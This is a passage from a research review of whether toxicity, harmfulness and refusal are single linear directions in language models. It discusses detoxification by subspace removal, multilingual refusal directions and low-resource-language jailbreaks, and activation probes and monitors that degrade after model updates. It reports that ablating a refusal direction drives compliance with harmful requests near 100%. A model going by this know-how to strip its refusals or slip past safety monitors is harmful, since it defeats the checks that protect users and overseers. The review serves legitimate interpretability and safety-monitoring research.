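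The best evidence for a single dimension comes from research on hate speech, a narrower concept than toxicity. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) combines ten items, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide, into one score. Its model also estimates how strict each of 11,143 annotators is, so two people can rate a comment differently without either being wrong. The scores had a reliability of 94%, but a Rasch model assumes a single dimension, and high reliability doesn't test that assumption. The hate speech scores correlated at 0.655 with a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, but at only 0.423 with Jigsaw's identity-attack classifier, although hate speech is by definition an attack on identity. The lower correlation may just mean that the identity-attack classifier is poor.

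### Reading, recognizing and writing toxic text

Suppose a user pastes in an abusive message and asks how to reply. The input is toxic, and a good model should recognize that without giving a toxic answer. A direction that tracks the toxicity of the input, the model's recognition of it, or the toxicity of the answer need not track the other two.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses reading to find the source of writing. The researchers trained a probe on 561,808 labelled comments, then searched GPT-2's MLP layers for vectors that point the same way. An MLP's output is

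m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

where the "value vectors" vᵢ are fixed and the weights mᵢ depend on the input. Value vectors that resemble the probe should push the model towards toxic words. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) starts from writing instead. It describes a method that collects the model's own continuations of 2,000 prompts and keeps the activations only for tokens whose removal makes the text clearly less toxic.

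Using a probe to find the vectors that produce toxic text works badly for removing toxicity. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes with over 94% accuracy, then silenced the 500 value vectors most similar to the probe. On a scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity of the output fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They conclude that the remaining vectors can still combine to produce toxic text, so a toxic subspace has to be removed as a whole.

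The first half of this seems right, but it doesn't require more than one toxic direction. Suppose toxic output depends only on the first of two coordinates, and two value vectors are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Each has a cosine of 0.45 with the toxic direction, so a search for toxic vectors could easily miss both. Their sum is (1, 0), which lies entirely along the toxic direction. The experiment shows that many neurons contribute to toxicity, but their contributions could all lie along the same direction.

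*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) examined how language models recognize hate speech. Nine models rated comments using the ten hate speech items, and a scale built from their ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But measurement invariance failed. Given their overall strictness, the models were more likely than expected to apply the general "hate speech" label and generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. Thirty of the 90 combinations of model and item departed significantly from the human scale, as did 82 of the 126 combinations of model and targeted group. All nine models were more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful. A model can therefore rank comments much as people do while applying the individual labels differently.

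### The global toxic subspace

In 2021, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, had already proposed that toxicity occupies a few dimensions of a model's sentence representations. ProFS, the method in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), finds a separate toxic subspace at each layer and removes it from the model's weights. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, argued that the layers share one subspace. Their method, GloSS, has four steps:

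1. Feed the model 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. At each layer, subtract the MLP outputs within each pair, and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in the centred differences.
2. Find the words that each direction promotes most, and score the direction by the share of them on a list of bad words.
3. Keep the high-scoring directions from all layers, and reduce them to a few perpendicular ones with principal components analysis.
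4. Remove these directions from the MLP weights by replacing W with (I − P)W, where P projects onto the subspace.

The table shows the average toxicity of the models' output on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The first three rows come from the 2025 study and the others from its 2026 successor.

| Model | Dimensions removed by GloSS | No removal | ProFS | GloSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 4 | 0.480 | 0.268 | 0.208 |
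| GPT-J 6B | 5 | 0.453 | 0.374 | 0.283 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 0.425 | 0.304 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 |

Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect, so GloSS does find directions that matter for toxic output. It is less clear whether it needs more than one of them. In the 2025 study, the five highest-scoring directions in GPT-2 came from different layers but had cosines close to 1 with each other, so they seem to be the same direction. In the 2026 study, the cosines were close to 1 between some layers and lower between others, and Duan and colleagues take the lower ones as evidence of several distinct toxic directions. Some of these directions are probably noise, though. For instance, the last layer's direction in Qwen3 promotes words like "Conference" and "Broadcasting".

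The number of dimensions is weak evidence too, because it depends on the settings. In the 2026 study, GloSS kept enough components to explain 75 or 80% of the variance among the chosen directions, and a higher cutoff would have given a larger subspace.

Neither study compares removing the whole subspace with removing only its first direction, which would be the most useful comparison. The closest test is by Duan and colleagues, who varied how many components they removed from Qwen3-14B. Removing more made the output less toxic but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. This suggests that the first direction doesn't capture all of the toxicity, though the later ones may carry a lot besides toxicity. For example, the second direction in GPT-J promotes "males" and "Females".

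About half of the toxicity remains after GloSS, but that doesn't mean there are more toxic directions to find. GloSS edits only the MLP weights, and in the larger models only from a middle layer onwards, so attention heads can still write along the directions it removes.

A bigger concern is that GloSS may mostly find obscenity. It would drop a direction that promotes threats made of ordinary words, because that direction would score badly against a list of bad words. In one example from the 2026 study, the prompt was "Get your head out of your... let's be polite here". Qwen3-14B originally finished the insult with a vulgar word, and the text scored 0.855 for toxicity. After GloSS, the model wrote "your posterior and get to work!", which scored 0.011 even though it is still an insult. This is only one example, but the same pattern could lie behind the average scores. *Characterising Toxicity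 in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' toxic output scores higher for profanity and insults than for threats and identity attacks, so removing swear words alone could lower the average a lot.

### A failed search for a toxicity direction

Yu and colleagues, who found cones of directions for simple facts, also tried to find one for toxicity, as they describe in an appendix. They used ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 toxic and harmless phrases about minority groups. They couldn't train a cone because they needed a valid single direction to start from, and neither of the two they tried worked. When they ablated a difference in means, the model stopped refusing outright but still didn't write toxic text. When they ablated the difference in activations between a model that generates toxic text and one that doesn't, the output became unintelligible.

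Yu and colleagues may have found no cone for toxicity because of a flaw in their method, which also failed to find one for sentiment, a concept that earlier work had found to be linear. A null result is informative only if the method would probably have found a cone that existed, so this result is not good evidence that toxicity has several components.

The test also measured what the model wrote, although the directions came at least partly from text it read. A model could represent the toxicity of a phrase along one direction, but there is little reason to expect that removing that direction would make its writing more toxic. The partial success with refusals suggests that the difference in means captured part of what makes the model refuse. The result does count against the specific claim that a simple difference in means on ToxiGen gives a direction that controls toxic output.

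### One direction between safe and unsafe text

The strongest evidence for the opposing view, that safety concepts are unidimensional, comes from Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They studied eight small models, four of them Llama- and Qwen-style text generators with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they found the layer where one direction best separates safe from unsafe text, then trained a linear probe there on only 500 examples. The tests covered eight domains, including law, finance and social media, as well as prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions), toxicity detection on ToxiGen, and 16 non-English languages.

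The results are F1 scores, which are high only if a detector both catches most unsafe text and raises few false alarms. Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.99 in finance, 0.98 in law and about 0.8 on social media. The probes beat several dedicated safety classifiers on every task. This is good evidence that one layer and one direction are enough for detection within a domain.

However, Ermellino and colleagues trained a separate probe for every domain and every language. "A single direction" here means one direction per setting, and the results don't show whether those directions agree with each other. Their causal test doesn't help either. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's own direction from unsafe activations, fed the result back into the same probe, and found that nearly all of them became "safe". If the probe's score is w·x + b, then subtracting α times the unit vector along w gives

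w·x + b − α|w|

The score must fall, whatever the probe has learned. The test never looks at what the model does with the changed activations.

Toxicity was the hardest task. Its F1 of 0.68 to 0.75 is not far above the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging everything in an evenly split test set. Ermellino and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction does not fully capture subtle harm.

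Even a very good score would have been compatible with several components, for two reasons. First, different kinds of toxicity occur together. In the comments about LGBTQIA+ people, a detector that responded only to identity attacks would still catch 95% of the insults, 91% of the obscene comments and 27 of the 28 threats. It would look like a general toxicity detector even though it represented only one of the four subtypes.

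The second is that one direction can add up unrelated signals, as in the example with ten kinds of dishonesty. This works better when the signals are stronger. Suppose there are four kinds of toxicity, and each raises its own coordinate by δ standard deviations. A probe that sums the coordinates also sums their independent noise, which then has a standard deviation of √4 = 2, so the probe separates toxic from harmless text by δ/2 standard deviations. If δ is 4, the summed probe has an AUROC of 0.92, and a separate probe for each kind would have 0.998. If δ is 2, the figures are 0.76 and 0.92.

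Finance and law could therefore involve several strong signals that one direction captures easily, while ToxiGen could involve several weak signals that one direction captures poorly. But a single weak signal would also give poor results on ToxiGen. Training a separate probe for each minority group in the dataset would help distinguish these two explanations, since separate probes should do clearly better only if the groups involve different directions.

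## Whether the concepts hold across languages

A detector can work in every language without detecting the same thing in each. Ermellino and colleagues' probes separated safe from unsafe text in 16 non-English languages, but each language had its own probe, so the probes could have had nothing in common. The steps psychometricians use to test measurement invariance help clarify what a multilingual result establishes. Each level in the table assumes the ones above it.

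| Level | What must be the same in every language | Nearest psychometric term |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Some direction separates harmful from harmless prompts | Configural invariance |
| Direction | One direction separates them, by the same amount | Metric invariance |
| Threshold | A given score means the same degree of harm | Scalar invariance |
| Effect | A given score leads to the same behaviour | None |

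The studies below all concern harmful requests, so they say little about honesty or sycophancy in other languages.

### A refusal direction that works in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for a shared direction in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, and computed a refusal direction as the difference between the mean activations on the harmful and harmless English prompts. Ablating this direction greatly reduced refusals in the other languages too, in models from four families. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well. Adding the English, German or Thai direction, the only three they tried adding, brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero in most languages.

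Wang and colleagues compared directions from different languages at the layer and token where they had extracted the refusal direction. The cosine similarities were consistently high, which fits the earlier results.

Some of this similarity may come from the dataset. The harmful prompts come from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so the two sets also differ in topic and style, and those differences remain after translation. But we wouldn't expect a direction that only distinguished the two sets to control refusals, so the dataset can't be the whole explanation.

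"Safety-aligned languages" in the title means languages in which the model already refuses reliably. The cut-off is loose, since Thai counts even though Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21% of harmful requests in Thai. Yoruba was the one clear exception among the 14 languages, as the three main models complied with 57 to 83% of harmful requests in it even without any intervention. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered compliance only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, but to zero in most other languages.

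With only one exception, we can't tell whether the problem is specific to Yoruba or common to low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after a direction from each language was ablated.

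| Source of the ablated direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 5% | 25% | 88% | 92% |
| English | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% | 72% | 85% |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% | 89% | 92% |

The English direction reduces refusals in every language tested, but the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English and doesn't reduce refusals even in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail to affect refusal reliably in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%.

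The asymmetry makes sense if the English direction picks out something the model uses in every language, while the Bashkir difference in means mostly reflects other things. At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English one. The similarity peaked at later layers, so the model may represent harm in Bashkir at a different depth, which a monitor that reads one fixed layer would miss.

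### Two conflicting studies of low-resource languages

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it and failed to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tests which happens in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 23 languages grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its behaviour alone gives no sign that it can tell them apart.

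The model's activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones across languages. Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them. They call it a harmfulness direction, although they compute it in much the same way as Wang and colleagues compute a refusal direction. The low-resource results support the name, because the direction still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones when the model refuses neither.

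Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the shared direction. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with translations that native speakers had corrected and versions that they had adapted to local culture. Their main measure is the "retained component":

retained component = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

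Here r_en is the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts in English, and r_L is the same difference in language L. The measure is close to a ratio of loadings. It gives the rise in score along the English direction from harmless to harmful prompts in language L, as a share of the same rise in English. For the literal translations, it was between −7% and 9% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B.

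The two studies can't both be right about the same prompts. They share two models and two languages, and for Qwen they use almost the same layer (15 and 16). Oppong and colleagues report a retained component of about −1% for both Swahili and Amharic in Qwen, which means harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones. That is hard to reconcile with an AUROC far above 0.5.

The most likely cause is the choice of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel English and Twi text for Twi, and versions of the Aya instruction dataset for the other languages. Their difference vectors therefore contain the difference between harmful and harmless prompts plus any other differences between the datasets, such as length or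 style.

A mismatch between datasets could make an identical harm direction look very different across languages. Suppose harm adds the same vector of length 1 in English and in Hausa, and the mismatch adds a vector of length 3 in each language, at right angles to harm and to the other language's mismatch. The two difference vectors then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the retained component is 10%. The literal and localized prompts in Hausa would have almost the same difference vector, because both subtract the same harmless average. Oppong and colleagues also found this, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996.

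The two studies disagree mostly about data. Their interpretations are closer than their titles suggest, since Oppong and colleagues also think that models represent the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. Recomputing the retained component with translated harmless prompts would be an easy check, but it might not fully reconcile the two studies, because Ivanova used translated harmless prompts and still found the Bashkir direction at right angles to the English one. Some languages may be so rare in the training data that they don't share a direction with other languages.

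### The threshold that shifts

If the direction still works in low-resource languages, the missing refusals need another explanation. Aziz and colleagues found that the scores of low-resource prompts shift downwards, so fewer harmful prompts reach the range in which the model normally refuses. This resembles the earlier example of a probe with a fixed alarm threshold, which missed two-thirds of the harmful prompts in language B even though AUROC stayed at 0.998.

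The clearest evidence that the threshold matters comes from Llama. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier on the harmfulness scores and used it to decide when to strengthen or weaken refusal. They measured the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, which was 26.6 percentage points in the unmodified Llama across the six low-resource languages. With a classifier trained and calibrated only on high-resource languages, the gap shrank to 19.0 points. Adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language raised it to 41.5. Averaged over the three models, the same treatment raised the gap from 34 to 54.5 points.

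Scalar invariance therefore fails, and this is the clearest failure in the study. Metric invariance probably fails too, though less badly. An AUROC of 0.85 is well below what the same kind of direction achieves when harmful and harmless prompts are cleanly separated. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are only about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and even the best threshold would miss 23% of harmful prompts and flag 23% of harmless ones. Moving the threshold helps a lot, but it can't restore the separation lost in the activations.

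### Language difficulty and prompt-specific gaps

The same question arises for test scores, where researchers don't need access to activations. Zhang and colleagues, whose factor analysis of MultiJail found mainly one dimension, extended their IRT model to ten languages:

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

As in the two-parameter model, α_i is the discrimination of prompt i, β_i is its difficulty, and θ_j is the general safety of model j. The other three terms are about language L:

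- γ_L is how much harder the language makes every prompt.
- δ_jL is how much safer or less safe model j is in that language than in English.
- τ_iL is how much harder prompt i is in that language than its English difficulty and γ_L would predict.

All three are zero in English. A large τ is a case of differential item functioning (DIF), with languages as the groups.

The data can't determine all these terms without further assumptions, because adding 1 to γ_L and subtracting 1 from every τ_iL gives exactly the same predictions. Researchers solve this with anchor items, which they assume are equally difficult in every group after accounting for the group's general effect. Zhang and colleagues dropped prompts that almost every model or almost no model handled safely, computed a standard DIF statistic between English and each other language, and chose the 40 prompts with the lowest averages.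 They then held τ close to zero for these prompts.

The anchors are only relatively invariant. A conventional search for prompts that behave the same way in all ten languages found none. In a separate check, the chosen anchors still showed one type of DIF in an average of 3 of the 9 non-English languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. In simulations, the selection method worked well when DIF made some prompts harder and others easier, but it did worse than picking anchors at random when half the prompts were harder and none were easier. The DIF estimates from the real data are fairly evenly mixed, with 59% positive and 41% negative, but they already depend on the anchors.

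Anchors also can't separate γ_L from δ_jL. Adding the same amount to γ_L and to every model's δ_jL leaves the predictions unchanged, so "Swahili makes the test harder" and "every model is less safe in Swahili" fit the responses equally well. The choice between them depends only on the statistical model's assumptions. Differences between language models are unaffected, because a change that affects every model equally cancels out.

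Those differences are large. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. These 22 come from only six of the 16 base models, four of them versions of Grok, so the count overstates how widespread the pattern is.

Grok probably understood the low-resource prompts, since only 2.2% of its responses showed signs that it hadn't, so poor comprehension doesn't seem to explain its result. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the original English wording works better as an attack than any translation, partly because 22 of 53 configurations were also least safe in English on XSafety, which was translated by a different method. But the original wording could have an advantage whichever method is used. A better reason for doubt is that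 GPT models answered the same prompts and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. The direction of the language gap evidently depends on the developer, so no single correction for a language will work for every model.

The prompt-specific gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, where 44% and 34% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than in English even after allowing for the general effect of the language. In the other seven languages, the share was 17 to 27%. Prompts about theft and weapons were overrepresented among the largest gaps. Individual gaps are less certain because they depend on using English as the baseline. When Zhang and colleagues used other baselines, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 entries on average.

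### How translation errors imitate a failure of invariance

Testing invariance means comparing the same item across groups, and a mistranslated prompt is a different item. Native speakers found that a MultiJail request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming a car in translation, and that "roofie a drink" had become "steal a drink". A model that responds differently to the original and the mistranslation may still be treating both languages the same way.

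Such errors look like a weaker loading in the activations. In language A from the earlier example, harmful prompts average 2, harmless ones average 0, both have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the alarm threshold is 1. Suppose a translator accidentally makes a fifth of the harmful prompts harmless, but the researcher still labels them as harmful. The average score of the "harmful" prompts falls to 1.6, AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.90, and the detection rate falls from 98% to 79%, even though the model has not changed. If the translator instead makes every harmful prompt slightly vaguer, all their scores fall a little, and a study that uses only harmful prompts will report a shifted threshold.

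Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. The poor ones had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. If a model handles a prompt of average discrimination safely 94% of the time in English, a τ of 0.58 lowers that rate to 76%, while a τ of 0.13 lowers it to about 92%.

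Bad translations are too rare to explain most of the gaps, however. Automatic measures of translation quality account for about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers also reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to American social security numbers. With such a mismatch, even a faithful translation is not quite the same test item.

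Machine translation could be worse for low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues checked their translations by translating the prompts back into English and measuring their similarity to the originals. For harmful prompts, similarity was 88 to 94 out of 100 in the low-resource languages and 93 to 96 in the high-resource ones. They acknowledge that this check doesn't test whether a prompt sounds natural or seems equally harmful to a native speaker.

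The results on IndoSafety are more reassuring. The unmodified models refused only 6 to 16% of its harmful prompts, but the classifier still labeled about 95% of them as harmful. Native speakers wrote or edited the prompts in Indonesian and related languages, so bad translation can't be the main cause of refusal failures like these.

### From recognizing harm to refusing

Even with a corrected threshold and good detection of harm, the same score can affect behaviour differently across languages in some models. After calibration, for 25% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages in Qwen and 26% in Llama, the classifier correctly labelled the prompt as harmful and the intervention strengthened the harmfulness direction, but the model still didn't refuse. The figure was under 1% in Gemma, and 52% for Qwen in Amharic.

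A model that doesn't refuse may give an unusable answer rather than a harmful one. When Oppong and colleagues asked Qwen a question in Twi, it replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof, and some Amharic prompts produced strings that aren't real words. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) classified the non-harmful answers of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In English, 70% of them were genuine refusals. In six other languages, the share was between 23% and 61%, and in most of the remaining cases the models failed to produce a usable answer. A model can therefore look safer in a low-resource language than it is if only harmful answers are counted, and more compliant than it is if only refusals are counted.

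If models recognize harm in most languages but don't act on it, training on the shared representation should help. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LASA*. They found the layer where activations cluster most strongly by meaning rather than by language, which was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a small classifier there to recognize harmful requests, using only English, Chinese and Korean. When the classifier detects harm, the system adds a written note telling the model to refuse in the user's language. They also trained the model to follow these notes.

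The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded with Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column gives the range for six standard training methods that used the same three languages.

| Test | Before training | Standard methods | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, English | 4% | 0–2% | 0% |
| MultiJail, Swahili | 56% | 44–57% | 13% |
| MultiJail, Bengali | 27% | 11–19% | 5% |
| HarmBench, Swahili | 86% | 56–79% | 25% |
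| HarmBench, Bengali | 52% | 14–38% | 16% |

On MultiJail's Swahili prompts, ordinary safety training in three languages barely reduced successful attacks, whereas LASA removed about three-quarters of them. With the classifier at Llama's final layer, an average of 8.0% of attacks succeeded across languages, compared with 2.8% at the chosen layer. Both results fit the view that a middle layer represents harm in a form that many languages share, and that ordinary training doesn't connect that representation to refusal in every language.

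But the gap only narrows, and part of what remains is probably due to weaker comprehension, since the classifier was more accurate in Swahili in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili. LASA's written note replaces whatever internal link to refusal the model lacks, so the method's success doesn't mean that a harmfulness score now has the same effect in every language.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones, because Yang and colleagues don't report over-refusal rates. They report that general ability held steady on tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation, but exam questions might not reveal over-refusal because they rarely resemble harmful requests. The missing rates matter particularly in low-resource languages, where thresholds shift. A classifier that flagged too many Swahili prompts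 would also lower the attack success rate.

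## Whether the concepts hold across training stages and model families

The four levels from the comparison of languages (structure, direction, threshold and effect) also apply when comparing models. But the cosine between directions from two models is meaningful only if the models share coordinates. Checkpoints from one training run do, and so do successive releases if the developer built the new version from the old weights, which developers don't always disclose. Independently trained families don't share coordinates, so researchers need a mapping between them before they can compare directions.

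### Harmfulness during one model's training

Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they computed a difference in means between harmless prompts and each of seven categories of harm, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violations, plus a pooled category. They always used layer 15, where the pooled direction worked best in the finished chat model.

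AUROC was already very high at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything. A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, so a direction can separate two sets of prompts by their vocabulary. Rewording the test prompts lowered early AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but it stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The untrained network's AUROC fell to about chance only when the harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure.

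Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 detected harm throughout pretraining but did worse on post-trained checkpoints. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and post-trained ones. But this test used the original prompts, so the transfer was probably due in part to vocabulary. Even the untrained network's direction, which can't have represented harm, eventually reached a high AUROC on later checkpoints.

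The directions also turned during training. Their cosines form three blocks (early to middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training), and the largest single change came with supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. A direction can turn a long way without losing much AUROC. For example, if harmful and harmless prompts are 8 standard deviations apart along the new direction and noise is equal in all directions, an old direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the new one still separates them by 4 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998.

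The categories neither merged nor drifted apart. Most of their arrangement was in place by step 100,000, with violence, drugs, financial crime and non-violent crime close together and privacy furthest away. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the pooled direction during supervised fine-tuning. But post-training doesn't bring all related concepts together. Ying and colleagues found that it moved sycophantic lying away from other kinds of truth. As with the 11 kinds of refusal, shared harmless prompts probably inflate the cosines in Olmo, and so does including all seven categories in the pooled direction.

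Maruyama and Pace then used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished chat model. The earliest directions produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect on refusal. Those from about step 100,000 onwards had modest effects, and those from post-training had much larger ones. By contrast, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the post-trained model. The results may differ because the studies measured different behaviours. Models learn to refuse mostly in post-training, so there is little reason to expect an early harmfulness direction to control refusal.

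### Probes after an update

A developer who fine-tunes a model may keep using the old probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether probes still work after a model is updated, using Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmfulness, private information, high-stakes situations, and whether a request is unsafe or only sounds unsafe. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with small add-on matrices (LoRA) did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%.

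The damage varied a lot between concepts. Across all the updates, 57% of the privacy probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of the harmfulness probes and 8% of the unsafe-request probes. That ranking may not hold for other models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used the same set of safe and unsafe requests, XSTest, and reports that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 0.08 to 0.10 after refusal fine-tuning.

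The concepts themselves mostly persisted. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In psychometric terms, configural invariance held, but metric invariance often failed.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found almost the opposite pattern. They trained harmfulness probes on one public model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to its successor. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 in the 18 main comparisons, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in another. The table shows six of the comparisons.

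| Update | False-alarm rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 times | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, 8B chat | 2.3 times | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3 to 3.5, mini chat | 1.2 times | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
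| Qwen2 to 2.5, 7B chat | 1.0 times | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The Mistral chat update is the most worrying for a monitor because it halved detection while barely changing AUROC. This is the same failure of scalar invariance as in the low-resource languages, and a small shift is enough to cause it. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, moving them up by 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%, close to the increase in the table's first row. Changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores predicted the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the comparisons where Shire and Kim had registered a prediction. The Llama, Qwen and OLMo updates in the table also changed the text surrounding each prompt, so not all of the shift comes from the weights.

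The high AUROC also suggests that these successive releases share a coordinate system. An unrelated model's axes would not correspond to those the probe was trained on, so the probe should do little better than guessing.

It is unclear why Duan saw large losses in AUROC and Shire and Kim didn't. Choosing the best layer doesn't explain the difference, because Shire and Kim also tested every second layer in their first group of models, and only 2 of those 156 comparisons met Duan's criteria for a failed probe. Differences between the probes may matter more. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 prompts and read only the last token. Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts, averaged over tokens, and regularized strongly, which makes a probe depend less on directions where activations vary little. Fine-tuning may disturb those directions most. The fine-tuning also differed, since some of Duan's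 specifically targeted refusal or private information.

Developers can often repair a probe without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as a repair, but most recoveries were nearly complete. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so fitting alone doesn't explain the repair.

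Realignment doesn't necessarily fix the threshold, though. When Shire and Kim realigned activations with ridge regression, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. But recomputing the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average rate to within 4% of its target in their first group of models.

### Finding altered safety training with a scanner

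Other updates remove safety training on purpose. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner for such changes. The scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how to build an explosive device and the other how to build a birdhouse. The scanner computes the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of prompts, then measures how many standard deviations separate the sets along that direction. It classifies safety training as intact if the separation is above 3.5 and as absent if it is below 2.

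The scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly when Messenger recalculated the thresholds each time without the model being tested. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 45% to 88%. Seven of the 14 were ordinary chat models, so labeling every model intact would have been right half the time, and a method with a true accuracy of 50% would get ten or more right about 9% of the time. The scanner may be useful, but 14 models are too few to establish how often it would work on new ones. The separations are also uncertain, since their confidence intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations and 62% of the intervals included the 3.5 cutoff.

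Messenger argues that two of the four errors reflect bad labels, because those models complied with over 90% of harmful requests and the scanner had rated them as unsafe. This is reasonable, but it changes the standard after the results are known. The other two errors are more informative. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with nearly every harmful request, yet its separation was 5.45, close to the original's 5.67, and its direction was largely unchanged. This model kept both the structure and the direction, and lost only their effect on behaviour.

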